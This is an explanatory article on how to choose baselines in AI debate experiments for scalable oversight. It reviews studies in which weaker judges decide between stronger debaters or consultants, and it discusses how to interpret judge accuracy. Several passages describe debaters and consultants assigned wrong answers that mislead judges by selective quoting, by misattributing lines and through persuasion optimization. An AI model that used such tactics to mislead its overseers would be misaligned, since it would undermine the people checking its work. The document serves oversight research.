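# Choosing baselines and controlling for what the judge already knows in AI debate experiments

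## What a debate experiment on closed questions measures

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable or less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Each debater tries to win, and the judge only has to follow the argument. Their case depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, and on the condition that debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal.

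Researchers usually test the claim with closed questions, which have a fixed set of answer options (nearly always two), one of which is correct. They count how often the judge picks the correct option after a debate and compare that with a baseline, which is how often the judge is right under some other arrangement. Debate can look like a large success or a small one depending on the baseline.

### A debate about a science-fiction story

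*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment whose design later studies reused in whole or in part. One of its questions asks who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a short story. In both answer options, she is the friend and neighbour of a character named Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In option A, they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In option B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. The judge, a person in this case, sees the question and the two options but not the story. Two copies of a language model can read the whole story, and each defends one option.

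The debate runs for three rounds. The debaters write simultaneously in each round, so neither can reply to the other until the next. Debater A opens with a line saying the pair had "hiked and searched most of the forenoon", and with Eddie's suggestion that they eat their sandwiches. Debater B opens with a passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive inside an atomic pile. In the second round, A replies that this explanation comes at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B argues that the hike was also an educational journey, and quotes Eddie on chain reactions. By the third round, B falls back on arguing that Teena keeps learning throughout the story, so the exact timing of the lesson matters little. The judge picks A with 85% confidence because the isotope discussion seems to have happened over dinner.

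The quotations are the main evidence here, and a program checks them. It searches the story for the quoted words, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and labels the quotation verified if it finds an exact match and unverified otherwise. Human judges see verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow, while model judges are told to trust only the verified ones. Khan and colleagues point out that without some such check, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a rival story and the judge could not tell.

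The program checks only the wording of quotations. In another of the debates, the question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul is looking for a source of protein, while the narrator is scouting the place for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong option quoted the narrator's lines, which do occur in the story, and attributed them to Paul. The other debater objected twice that the lines belonged to the narrator, but kept repeating one quotation and never produced a passage that settled who was speaking. The judge chose the wrong option at 55% confidence, partly because the highlighted text looked solid. Debates often fail this way. Khan and colleagues reviewed every wrong verdict by a human judge and found that the correct debater had chosen evidence poorly in 67% of those that followed a debate.

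### Why the experimenters know the answer and the judge cannot read the text

People want to use debate on questions that have no answer key, but an experiment needs one so that experimenters can tell whether the judge found the truth or was misled by the debaters. The experimenters therefore keep the key from the judge and the debaters. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same instructions apart from the option to defend, and told neither whether its option was correct. They had tried separate instructions, with tips on deception for the debater on the wrong side. Judges became more accurate, but this was because models that learned they were defending a falsehood tended to admit it.

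Hiding the story serves a different purpose, which is to put the judge at roughly the same disadvantage to the debaters as a person would have to a more capable AI system. This research is motivated by scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks the systems do better than people. Hiding the story is an easy way to create the disadvantage, because it makes a judge of ordinary ability a non-expert on that story, and the experimenters know exactly what the debaters have that the judge lacks.

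This makes the experiment somewhat less realistic. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that such a judge is only "artificially" limited. Future systems will probably also surpass people in mathematics, logical reasoning and factual knowledge, and a verified quotation is not much help to a judge who cannot follow the reasoning built on it.

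The stories and questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 four-option questions on 381 English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Freelance writers read a whole text before they wrote questions on it. Two groups of readers then tried each question, one reading at leisure and the other with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five seconds to answer. The HARD subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of the timed readers got wrong. On a fresh sample, the majority vote of three people reading at leisure was correct 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on HARD questions.

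Pang and colleagues also asked the leisurely readers which of the options they had rejected was the best distractor, meaning the most tempting wrong answer. Of the four options, Khan and colleagues kept only the correct one and the best distractor. They used only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free texts. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the judges were unlikely to have read them. Khan and colleagues also tightened the HARD criterion to require that every leisurely reader answered correctly and agreed that the question was answerable, and that fewer than half of the hurried readers answered correctly.

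The choice of distractor, the wrong answer one debater must defend, can affect the judge's accuracy. If that debater concedes, the judge learns the correct answer without a real debate, and accuracy goes up. Khan and colleagues found that concessions were common on other datasets, where a wrong answer is hard to defend, and rarer on QuALITY, where a long story usually contains something that can make the best distractor look true. Kenton and colleagues generally drew the wrong option at random instead, which probably leaves more questions on which one side has little to say.

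### What the scores mean

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct option. With two options, random guessing is right half the time, so the useful part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%, and an accuracy of 76% is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so accuracies from the two formats are not directly comparable.

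Khan and colleagues measured accuracy under several arrangements besides debate. In the judge-alone baseline, the judge sees only the question and the options. In assigned consultancy, a single expert who can read the story argues for an assigned option, which is correct in half the runs, while the judge questions it. The judge-with-text topline is the accuracy of a judge who gets the full story. In the debates and consultancies behind the main results, the expert was GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model. It wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a scoring model without access to the story selected the most persuasive one (best-of-N).

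| Judge | Alone | Assigned consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 48% for a model alone is consistent with guessing. A judge guessing at random on 400 questions, the size of the study's larger question set, would score at least two points above or below 50% more than 40% of the time. The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions, and the 60% for people alone comes from a separate, smaller round.

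A debate advantage is judge accuracy after debate minus judge accuracy under some baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret it. For human judges, the same debates and verdicts give an advantage of 28 points (88 − 60) over the judge alone and 10 points (88 − 78) over assigned consultancy.

The choice of baseline also changes how people compare with models. Model judges gain 76 − 48 = 28 points over the judge alone, the same as people. They gain 76 − 54 = 22 points over consultancy, more than twice as much as people. A lone consultant of uncertain honesty helped people a good deal but helped the models very little, so debate had more to add for the models.

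The topline allows one more reading. Khan and colleagues report what they call the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy under the protocol − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with the text − accuracy alone)

For model judges in the table, debate closes (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the gap between the baseline and judges who read the story, and consultancy closes about 13%. Judges who read a debate still score 16.5 points lower than those who read the story. We can't calculate this for human judges, because Khan and colleagues did not give them the text. Khan and colleagues instead use the 89% that Pang and colleagues found on HARD questions as a lower bound, since they had kept only questions that every leisurely reader got right. But that 89% comes from a different format, with four options, so the 88% that human judges reached with debate does not show that they had caught up with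 readers of the story.

### Three kinds of gap between judge and debaters

Hiding the story is only one way to put a judge at a disadvantage. In an appendix of advice to other researchers, Khan and colleagues distinguish three situations and recommend a baseline for each.

In experiments with an information gap, the debaters have material that the judge lacks, such as a story, though all of them may be copies of the same model. The recommended baseline is consultancy, because a consultant can also read the story, which keeps access to the text constant in the comparison. The judge alone would be an easy baseline to beat, since almost anyone who can show the judge genuine passages should be of some help, with or without an opponent.

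With a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are stronger models, for instance GPT-4-Turbo arguing before the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge could attempt the question unaided, so the baseline is its best performance alone, using either a few worked examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning. If there is no gap, a model judges copies of itself, and debate has to beat what the model achieves alone with those techniques. Any gain would be a form of self-improvement.

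Kenton and colleagues divide their tasks in a similar way. They call a task "extractive" when only the debaters can read the source text, and "closed" when there is no source text and the judge and debaters see the same information. But every question in these experiments is also closed in another sense, because it has fixed answer options, so "hidden-text task" and "shared-information task" are clearer names.

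Results differ sharply between tasks where the judge has the same information as the debaters and tasks where only the debaters can see the text. Khan and colleagues report that on nine of ten shared-information benchmarks, debates between copies of GPT-4, with GPT-4 as judge, gave lower accuracy than simpler ways of prompting the model. They also found no gain when GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2. They attribute this to the judge's ability to ignore the transcript and rely on its own knowledge, which a judge who can't see the text is unable to do. They also suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments. Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat the judge alone on the hidden-text tasks but had little or no advantage on the others. It beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, but they give this result somewhat less weight because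 a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is probably easy to beat.

These findings concern models from 2023 and 2024, and more recent work continues to test judges who have the same material as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and answer-only judging when a weaker model sees the problem and rates a stronger model's answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments before lay people and less capable models. They infer the capability gap from benchmark rankings, which they concede are a limited measure. Experimenters who hide a story from the judge know what the judge is missing, but they have to estimate a gap in ability.

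### The three main comparisons

Researchers mainly compare debate with three other arrangements, each suited to a different question. The judge-alone baseline, which papers also call the naive judge, direct QA or QA without article, tests whether a judge does better after a debate than with no help at all. Assigned consultancy tests whether debate protects the judge better than a single adviser who is wrong half the time. Open consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it believes correct, compares debate with simply asking a capable system for its answer and reasons. Carro and colleagues also record each judge's own answer before the debate begins, which shows whether the debate moved that judge towards the truth or away from it.

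## Comparing debate with the judge answering alone

The judge-alone baseline takes the least work of the three main comparisons, which is the best reason to require debate to beat it. In the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues, two debaters each wrote four versions of an argument in each of three rounds, so one verdict required 24 arguments. If the judge is no more accurate after a debate than it would have been alone, that extra work has not improved its supervision.

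Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge, because a consultant can make the judge worse. Suppose a judge scores 70% alone, 60% after consultancy and 70% after debate. Debate has a 10-point advantage only because consultancy led the judge to get questions wrong that it would have got right alone. Kenton and colleagues found a pattern like this on questions that include images. Consultancy did significantly worse than the judge alone, while debate and the judge alone did not differ significantly.

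They also set a demanding standard for debate. They write that strong evidence for it would be a significant win over the judge alone and, on hidden-text tasks, even a score that matches the judge-with-text topline. They say their results show neither. Debate did beat the judge alone on their hidden-text tasks, so they presumably mean that the win must extend to tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see.

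### Nine tasks and four judges

Three of the nine tasks hide a text from the judge. One uses QuALITY, the source of the science-fiction stories. Another uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third uses GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and gives only the debaters an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

On five text-only tasks, the judge and the debaters see the same material. One is GPQA, this time without the explanation. MMLU covers school and college subjects, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to draw false but common answers from language models. PrOntoQA is a set of artificial logic puzzles in which the wrong option is a correct chain of reasoning with its statements negated. Kenton and colleagues built GSM8KQA from grade-school word problems, with two short computer programs as the options, only one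 of which produces the right number. The ninth task, MMMU, combines college-level questions with images.

All the debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. By default, judges had to answer without writing out any reasoning, whether they worked alone or had read a debate. Kenton and colleagues pooled the tasks of each type and used permutation tests to estimate how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one they saw.

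| Judge | Debate against judge alone, hidden text | Debate against judge alone, shared text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best with the full article. Even Gemma 7B, a weak model, did better reading the article than learning about it from two stronger debaters.

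The results on shared text are harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and they point out that Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was as capable as the debaters. They treat the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, as the informative cases and conclude from them that debate has a small benefit or none.

Even the small benefit is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.037 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it comes from one of four tests, and a standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0125. The result for Gemini Pro 1.0 also does not rule out a modest gain. With 640 questions (five tasks of 128), a difference must reach about five points to be significant if accuracy is around 70% and the two scores are independent. Testing both arrangements on the same questions lowers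 that figure somewhat, but the experiment could still miss an advantage of two or three points.

The image task provides even weaker evidence. It has only 128 questions, so by the same rough calculation a difference would have to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only one of the four judges that could process images, so the judge and the debaters were the same model. We can therefore learn little from the reported p-value of 0.11 about whether debate helps a weaker judge with images.

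Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 judged wrongly, half from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and half from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often even after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the debater on the wrong side won by choosing a reading that suited its answer.

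In a separate test with one-round debates, Kenton and colleagues varied the debaters from Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5. On hidden-text tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 was a more accurate judge when the debaters were stronger. On shared-information tasks, its accuracy varied much less, perhaps because it could rely on its own view of the question.

### A stricter version of the baseline

Khan and colleagues used a stronger baseline when they tested GPT-4 on ten shared-information benchmarks, and debate lost to it on all of them except TruthfulQA. For each benchmark, they took the model's best score from four ways of prompting it: a plain question, five worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and an instruction to plan before solving. Taking the highest of four scores also lets the baseline benefit somewhat from luck, so a narrow loss for debate would mean little. But someone who wants accurate answers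 would use the best prompt available.

They suspected that the questions were too easy, since GPT-4 scored above 70% on all of these benchmarks when simply asked the question. So they tried GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40% even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Debate did not help. They had the impression, which they call anecdotal, that the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case. Hard questions leave the judge plenty of room to improve, but debaters can offer little help if they find the questions equally hard.

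### Measuring the gap that debate closes

Performance gap recovered is the gain in accuracy over the judge alone, as a share of the gap between the judge alone and the judge with the text. When GPT-4-Turbo judges debates, its unrounded accuracy is 75.6%, which gives a performance gap recovered of about 62%. This figure is fairly robust, falling only to about 60% if we replace the judge's 48% alone with the 50% expected from guessing.

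The share of the gap that debate recovers becomes unstable when the judge does almost as well alone as with the text. The judge's solo score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so an error in it distorts both. If a judge scores 85% alone, 87% after debate and 90% with the text, debate has recovered 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, of the gap. But an accuracy measured on a few hundred questions can easily be off by two points. Debate has recovered nothing if the true solo score is 87%, and 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, if it is 83%. At 89% the formula gives −200%, and at 90% it requires division by zero.

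This could happen on BoolQ, because models probably know many of the Wikipedia facts already, and Kenton and colleagues note that the article may be unnecessary. On such tasks, the three accuracies are more informative than the ratio. On shared-information tasks, the ratio has no obvious meaning, because there is no withheld text to supply the upper figure. An experimenter could use the debater's own accuracy as the upper figure, but the ratio would instead measure how much of a stronger model's ability reached the judge.

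### Evidence without arguments

The main objection to the judge-alone baseline is that it is easy to beat on hidden-text tasks, where any genuine passage should help a judge who is otherwise guessing. Khan and colleagues tested debaters who could supply only quotations, only arguments, or both. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, quotations alone produced higher accuracy than quotations with arguments, because any free prose helped the debater defending the wrong answer. A 28-point advantage over the judge alone may therefore come more from the quotations than from the debaters' arguments.

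The baseline is still a useful check on such tasks. If a judge who cannot see the text scores well above 50%, it either remembers the text or can guess the answer from the options. In both cases, the experiment has less room to show an effect. To find out whether the arguments help, an experimenter has to compare debate with a judge who gets the same evidence but reads no arguments.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) compared debate with the judge answering alone in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY passages and defend either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets from the passage. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50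 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers were harder to defend.

The judges were 194 online workers who, unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, could open the passage. They had 90 seconds with it, too short to read about 5,000 words but long enough to search for a phrase. Each worker rotated through three conditions, seeing the passage alone, the passage with snippets, or the passage with both snippets and arguments, and never saw the same question twice. Clicking on a snippet took the worker to its place in the passage.

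Parrish and colleagues picked each wrong option because hurried readers had often chosen it, because readers with unlimited time had named it the best distractor, or for both reasons. They reported accuracy separately for these three groups.

| Source of the wrong option | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
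| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The same answers support opposite conclusions under different baselines. Judges given both snippets and arguments score 3.7, 1.0 and 5.2 points higher in the three rows than judges given the passage alone, but 1.6, 2.8 and 4.6 points lower than judges given the passage with snippets. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the snippets helped and found no clear effect of the arguments. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

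One possible explanation was that the writers had worked independently, so nobody pointed out the weaknesses in the opposing case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a trial group of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. The comparison group again had the passage and the snippets. Seeing the arguments and counter-arguments made no statistically significant difference to how often judges were right or wrong. Under the milder incentive to abstain, judges with the arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges without them. When a stronger incentive led judges to abstain more often, the figures were 64.7% and 13.3% with arguments, and 66.7% and 13.7%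 without.

These null results do not contradict the large gains that Khan and colleagues reported two years later. In Parrish and colleagues' main experiments, every judge could open the passage and check claims against it, and the comparison group that saw snippets already had the kind of evidence that makes debate so useful when the text is hidden from the judge. Their debates were also shorter, and people rather than models wrote the arguments. Giving Khan and colleagues' human judges the debaters' verified quotations without the arguments would come closer to showing whether the arguments help beyond the quotations.

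### Giving the unaided judge a fair test

A second, opposite objection is that the baseline has an unfair advantage. Developers choose training methods partly by how well models answer benchmark questions directly, and users mostly ask models questions. Judging a debate is a much less familiar task for them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this favours the judge answering alone, and suggest that some training on debates could shift the comparison in debate's favour.

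Khan and colleagues found some evidence that models can improve at judging debates. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. It became more accurate when trained to give only the letter of the correct answer, matching Claude 2.1 without such training, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo gained about six points when its prompt included a few worked examples of judged debates. But Kenton and colleagues found no significant improvement from six examples, so the benefit may depend on the judge or the task.

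If a trained judge beat an untrained judge answering alone on a shared-information task, it might be because the trained judge had learned more about the subject. A fair comparison would train a second copy of the judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. This objection is hard to apply to people, since no one has trained them on benchmark questions. Parrish and colleagues' human judges gained nothing from arguments when they already had the evidence.

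Prompts and reasoning time raise a similar problem. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, the debaters reasoned privately before each argument, while the unaided judge had to answer immediately. Some of the gain from debate might therefore come simply from someone having worked through the problem. When they had judges write out their reasoning first, they were surprised to find that this either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. They suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself disregards the stronger models' better reasoning.

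That explanation can apply only when there is a debater or consultant to disregard. The finding also doesn't rule out that extra reasoning helps some judges working alone. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and models with more training in long reasoning may benefit more. It is safest to give the judge working alone the same choice of prompts, number of worked examples, freedom to reason and number of votes as the judge of a debate. When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo on each debate, its accuracy rose by about four points. That gain would look like an advantage of debate if the baseline judge had only one vote.

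### Human scores from different sets of questions

Khan and colleagues' best-known result, that people scored 60% alone and 88% after a debate, compares different sets of questions. The 88% comes from their main test, which used 47 questions and began in December 2023. The 60% comes from an experiment they started three weeks later, which used 24 other questions and collected 480 judgments. People remember what they have read, so a judge could not see the same question twice. All the questions had passed the same filters, but one set could still have been harder than the other.

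The second experiment was smaller than it looks, because its 480 judgments cover only 24 questions, with 20 answers to each. Asking more people the same questions does not make the set of questions more representative. If accuracy varied across questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average over 24 questions would have a standard error of about five points. The true accuracy of people working alone could then plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

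Uneven difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole 28-point difference. Human accuracy after a debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all of Khan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 debaters, which used different questions and somewhat different set-ups. But the size of debate's advantage is much less certain than the precise 28-point figure suggests.

In the main test, several judges answered each of the 47 questions under each form of debate and consultancy. The researchers could have avoided the problem by having one more group answer the same questions with no help. Parrish and colleagues had divided their workers in this way.

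The upper end of the human scale is uncertain too, since Khan and colleagues took the 89% for people with the text from QuALITY's creators. The three human figures give a performance gap recovered of (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60), or 97%, which would mean that debate was almost as good as reading the story. But Khan and colleagues expected their own judges to score higher than 89% with the text. If those judges scored 95%, the performance gap recovered would be 80%, and if they scored 100%, it would be 70%. We can't determine from the human data which of these results is closest.

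### Comparisons with newer models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests models from 2025 and 2026 on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The closest equivalent to the judge-alone baseline is a judge that sees the problem and the proposed solution but no argument about it.

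The study also records how often each judge can solve the problems itself, but that figure would be a misleading baseline because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. The debater models solved roughly 60% to 74% of the problems on their own but were right 76% to 91% of the time when checking a proposed solution. Subtracting a judge's solving rate from its checking accuracy would therefore attribute the difference in difficulty between the two tasks to debate.

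The results depended on whether the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In three of five model pairings it was, and judges who read the critic's response scored within three points of the critic. Debate therefore improved their scores by about as much as the critic's lead over the unaided judge. In the other two pairings, the critic had practically no lead and debate did not improve the judges' scores. The same reasoning would explain why Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing from debates between copies of itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* acknowledges.

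A critic can also lead the judge to do less checking of its own. In a review of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the judge had checked the solution itself in 67% of cases when it saw only the solution, but in only 16% after it had read the critic's opening statement. Its overall score hardly changed, so an experimenter who looked only at the score would have missed this drop.

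Some evidence suggests that weaker judges gain more from a longer exchange. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained on rewards from an AI judge. With a deliberately weakened judge, letting the first model reply to its critic raised accuracy almost to the level the standard judge reached without the reply. Preliminary tests with the standard judge had shown no benefit from the extra turn. Gemma 7B's results suggest that a judge can also be too weak to make use of a debate at all.

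An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Carro and colleagues compared the answers of a judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, before and after debates. Debate helped when the judge's initial leaning was correct and hurt when it was wrong. In the form of debate with the largest shifts, both effects were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.032), but they cancelled out across all the judgments.

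## Comparing debate with one expert assigned an answer

On a hidden-text task, a judge working alone is an easy baseline to beat because it hears from nobody who has read the text. In assigned consultancy, the judge hears from one expert who has read the text and defends an assigned answer, so the only difference from debate is that the expert has no opponent.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a single debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of material per round in both arrangements. A judge with no other information should also start at 50-50 in both, because one of the two debaters always argues for the wrong answer and the consultant does so half the time.

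Michael and colleagues also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in mind, and they describe consultancy as a worst-case version of it. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true claims from false ones, this rewards answers that merely sound true. The rater and the judge both face a single expert they cannot rely on, but the consultant is explicitly told to defend false answers, whereas a model in training might only gradually start misleading people, for instance by telling them what they want to hear.

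### The first experiment

Michael and colleagues used human debaters because they wanted the strongest they could find. Their 19 participants took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The questions were about QuALITY's science-fiction stories, and each needed more than a sentence or two of context. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from the story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters.

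The judge decided when to stop, and stated after each round how probable each answer seemed. The final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1.

| Experts | Arrangement | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
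| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Assigned consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Assigned consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

All the judges were human. When the experts were also human, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). Seeing more of the story cannot explain this advantage, because debates revealed only 3.5% of it on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies. Debate judges averaged a score of −0.89 and consultancy judges −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have earned by giving 50-50 odds at the start. Consultancy judges were right three times out of four, but the scoring rule penalizes long sessions and confident mistakes.

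The size of the advantage is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about zero to about 20 points if we treat the sessions as independent, but they were not fully independent because some questions and stories were repeated. Michael and colleagues also began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy baseline until June, and the group of participants changed in between. They ran partial checks for these differences.

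With GPT-4 as the expert, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly. The model was poor at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. But this null result is weak evidence that debate between models does not help. With 87 and 76 sessions, the data are compatible with anything from debate being about 10 points better than consultancy to about 15 points worse. Khan and colleagues later ran their first experiment with human judges on the same long-context version of GPT-4, without best-of-N sampling. They collected 567 judgments on 32 questions, and debate did better than consultancy, as it did in each of their later experiments that included both.

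### Why a judge who cannot tell scores 50%

An accuracy for assigned consultancy is the mean of two accuracies, one from the runs in which the expert defends the correct answer and one from the runs in which it defends the wrong answer. Let a be the share of correct assignments in which the judge agrees with the expert, and b the share of wrong assignments in which the judge agrees. Agreeing is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so

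accuracy = (a + (1 − b)) ÷ 2 = 50% + (a − b) ÷ 2

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between a and b. A judge who agrees with the expert equally often whether the expert argues for the right or the wrong answer scores exactly 50%, however trusting or suspicious the judge is.

| Judge | Agrees when the expert is right | Agrees when the expert is wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
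| Trusting, cannot tell | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Sceptical, cannot tell | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Trusting, can tell a little | 95% | 75% | 60% |
| Sceptical, can tell a little | 55% | 35% | 60% |

The formula helps us interpret published scores. Khan and colleagues report 54% accuracy for model judges, which means those judges agreed with correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with wrong ones. For human judges, whose accuracy was 78%, the difference was 56 points. Michael and colleagues report that human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The judges' overall accuracy was 74%, so if assignments were split evenly, they agreed with correct consultants about 88% of the time.

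The cancellation works only if correct and incorrect assignments carry equal weight. Suppose 60% of the assignments are correct by chance and the experimenter pools all the runs. The trusting judge in the third row would score 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 25 = 67%, and the sceptical judge in the fourth would score 59%, although both are equally good at telling right from wrong. Khan and colleagues avoided this with model judges by running every question with both assignments. With human judges, they assigned answers at random, so some judges had more correct consultants than others. When comparing individual judges, they therefore averaged each person's accuracy with correct consultants and accuracy with incorrect ones.

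*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses the same logic for its scoring. It runs a one-sided expert twice on each question, once for each answer, and takes the difference between the expert's scores in the two runs. If the score only records whether the judge agreed, that difference is a − b.

### Experts who are better at persuading

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as experts become more persuasive, since future systems probably will. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using various amounts of best-of-N sampling or of revision in response to a critic, and entered them in a tournament. They rated each debater by how often the judge chose its answer, without using the answer key. Then they had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings.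 With consultants, however, the judge became less accurate as best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive.

Their explanation is that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so picking the best of many arguments helped most when the consultant was defending a wrong one. In the formula, b rose faster than a. If a goes from 85% to 90% while b goes from 65% to 80%, the consultant wins more often, but accuracy falls from 60% to 55%.

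Some of the decline is just arithmetic, though. A consultant that wins 90% of all its runs must win at least 80% of those where it argues for the wrong answer, so the judge can be right at most 60% of the time. At a 100% win rate, accuracy must be 50%, and Khan and colleagues included that point when they fitted a line to their data. Debate has no such limit, because one copy wins every time a debater faces itself, and greater skill may or may not favour the copy with the correct answer. The rise in debate accuracy is therefore more informative than the decline in consultancy accuracy.

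Evidence from other experiments is more limited. Kenton and colleagues found no substantial loss of accuracy when their debaters wrote one version of each argument instead of choosing the best of four. However, their debater model chose among its own arguments, whereas Khan and colleagues usually had the judge's own model score the arguments. Even in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened when a different model did the scoring. Michael and colleagues' results were in the same direction as Khan and colleagues'. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people as debaters and consultants raised debate accuracy from 78% to 84% and lowered consultancy accuracy from 80% to 74%, though neither change was statistically significant on its own.

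Repeated votes had a similar effect. Majority voting helped GPT-4-Turbo when it judged debates but lowered its accuracy in consultancy by up to half a point. A majority vote reinforces the judge's existing leaning, so if the judge leans towards a consultant who is wrong, voting makes the mistake more likely.

### Why judges go wrong with a consultant

In Khan and colleagues' main test with human judges, 161 of the 953 verdicts were wrong. Judges erred in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Debate's advantage was statistically significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the experts (p = 0.048).

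In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges often suspected this and asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it did not exist. Judges were too trusting, accepting a claim with no plausible evidence, in only 14% of the failures.

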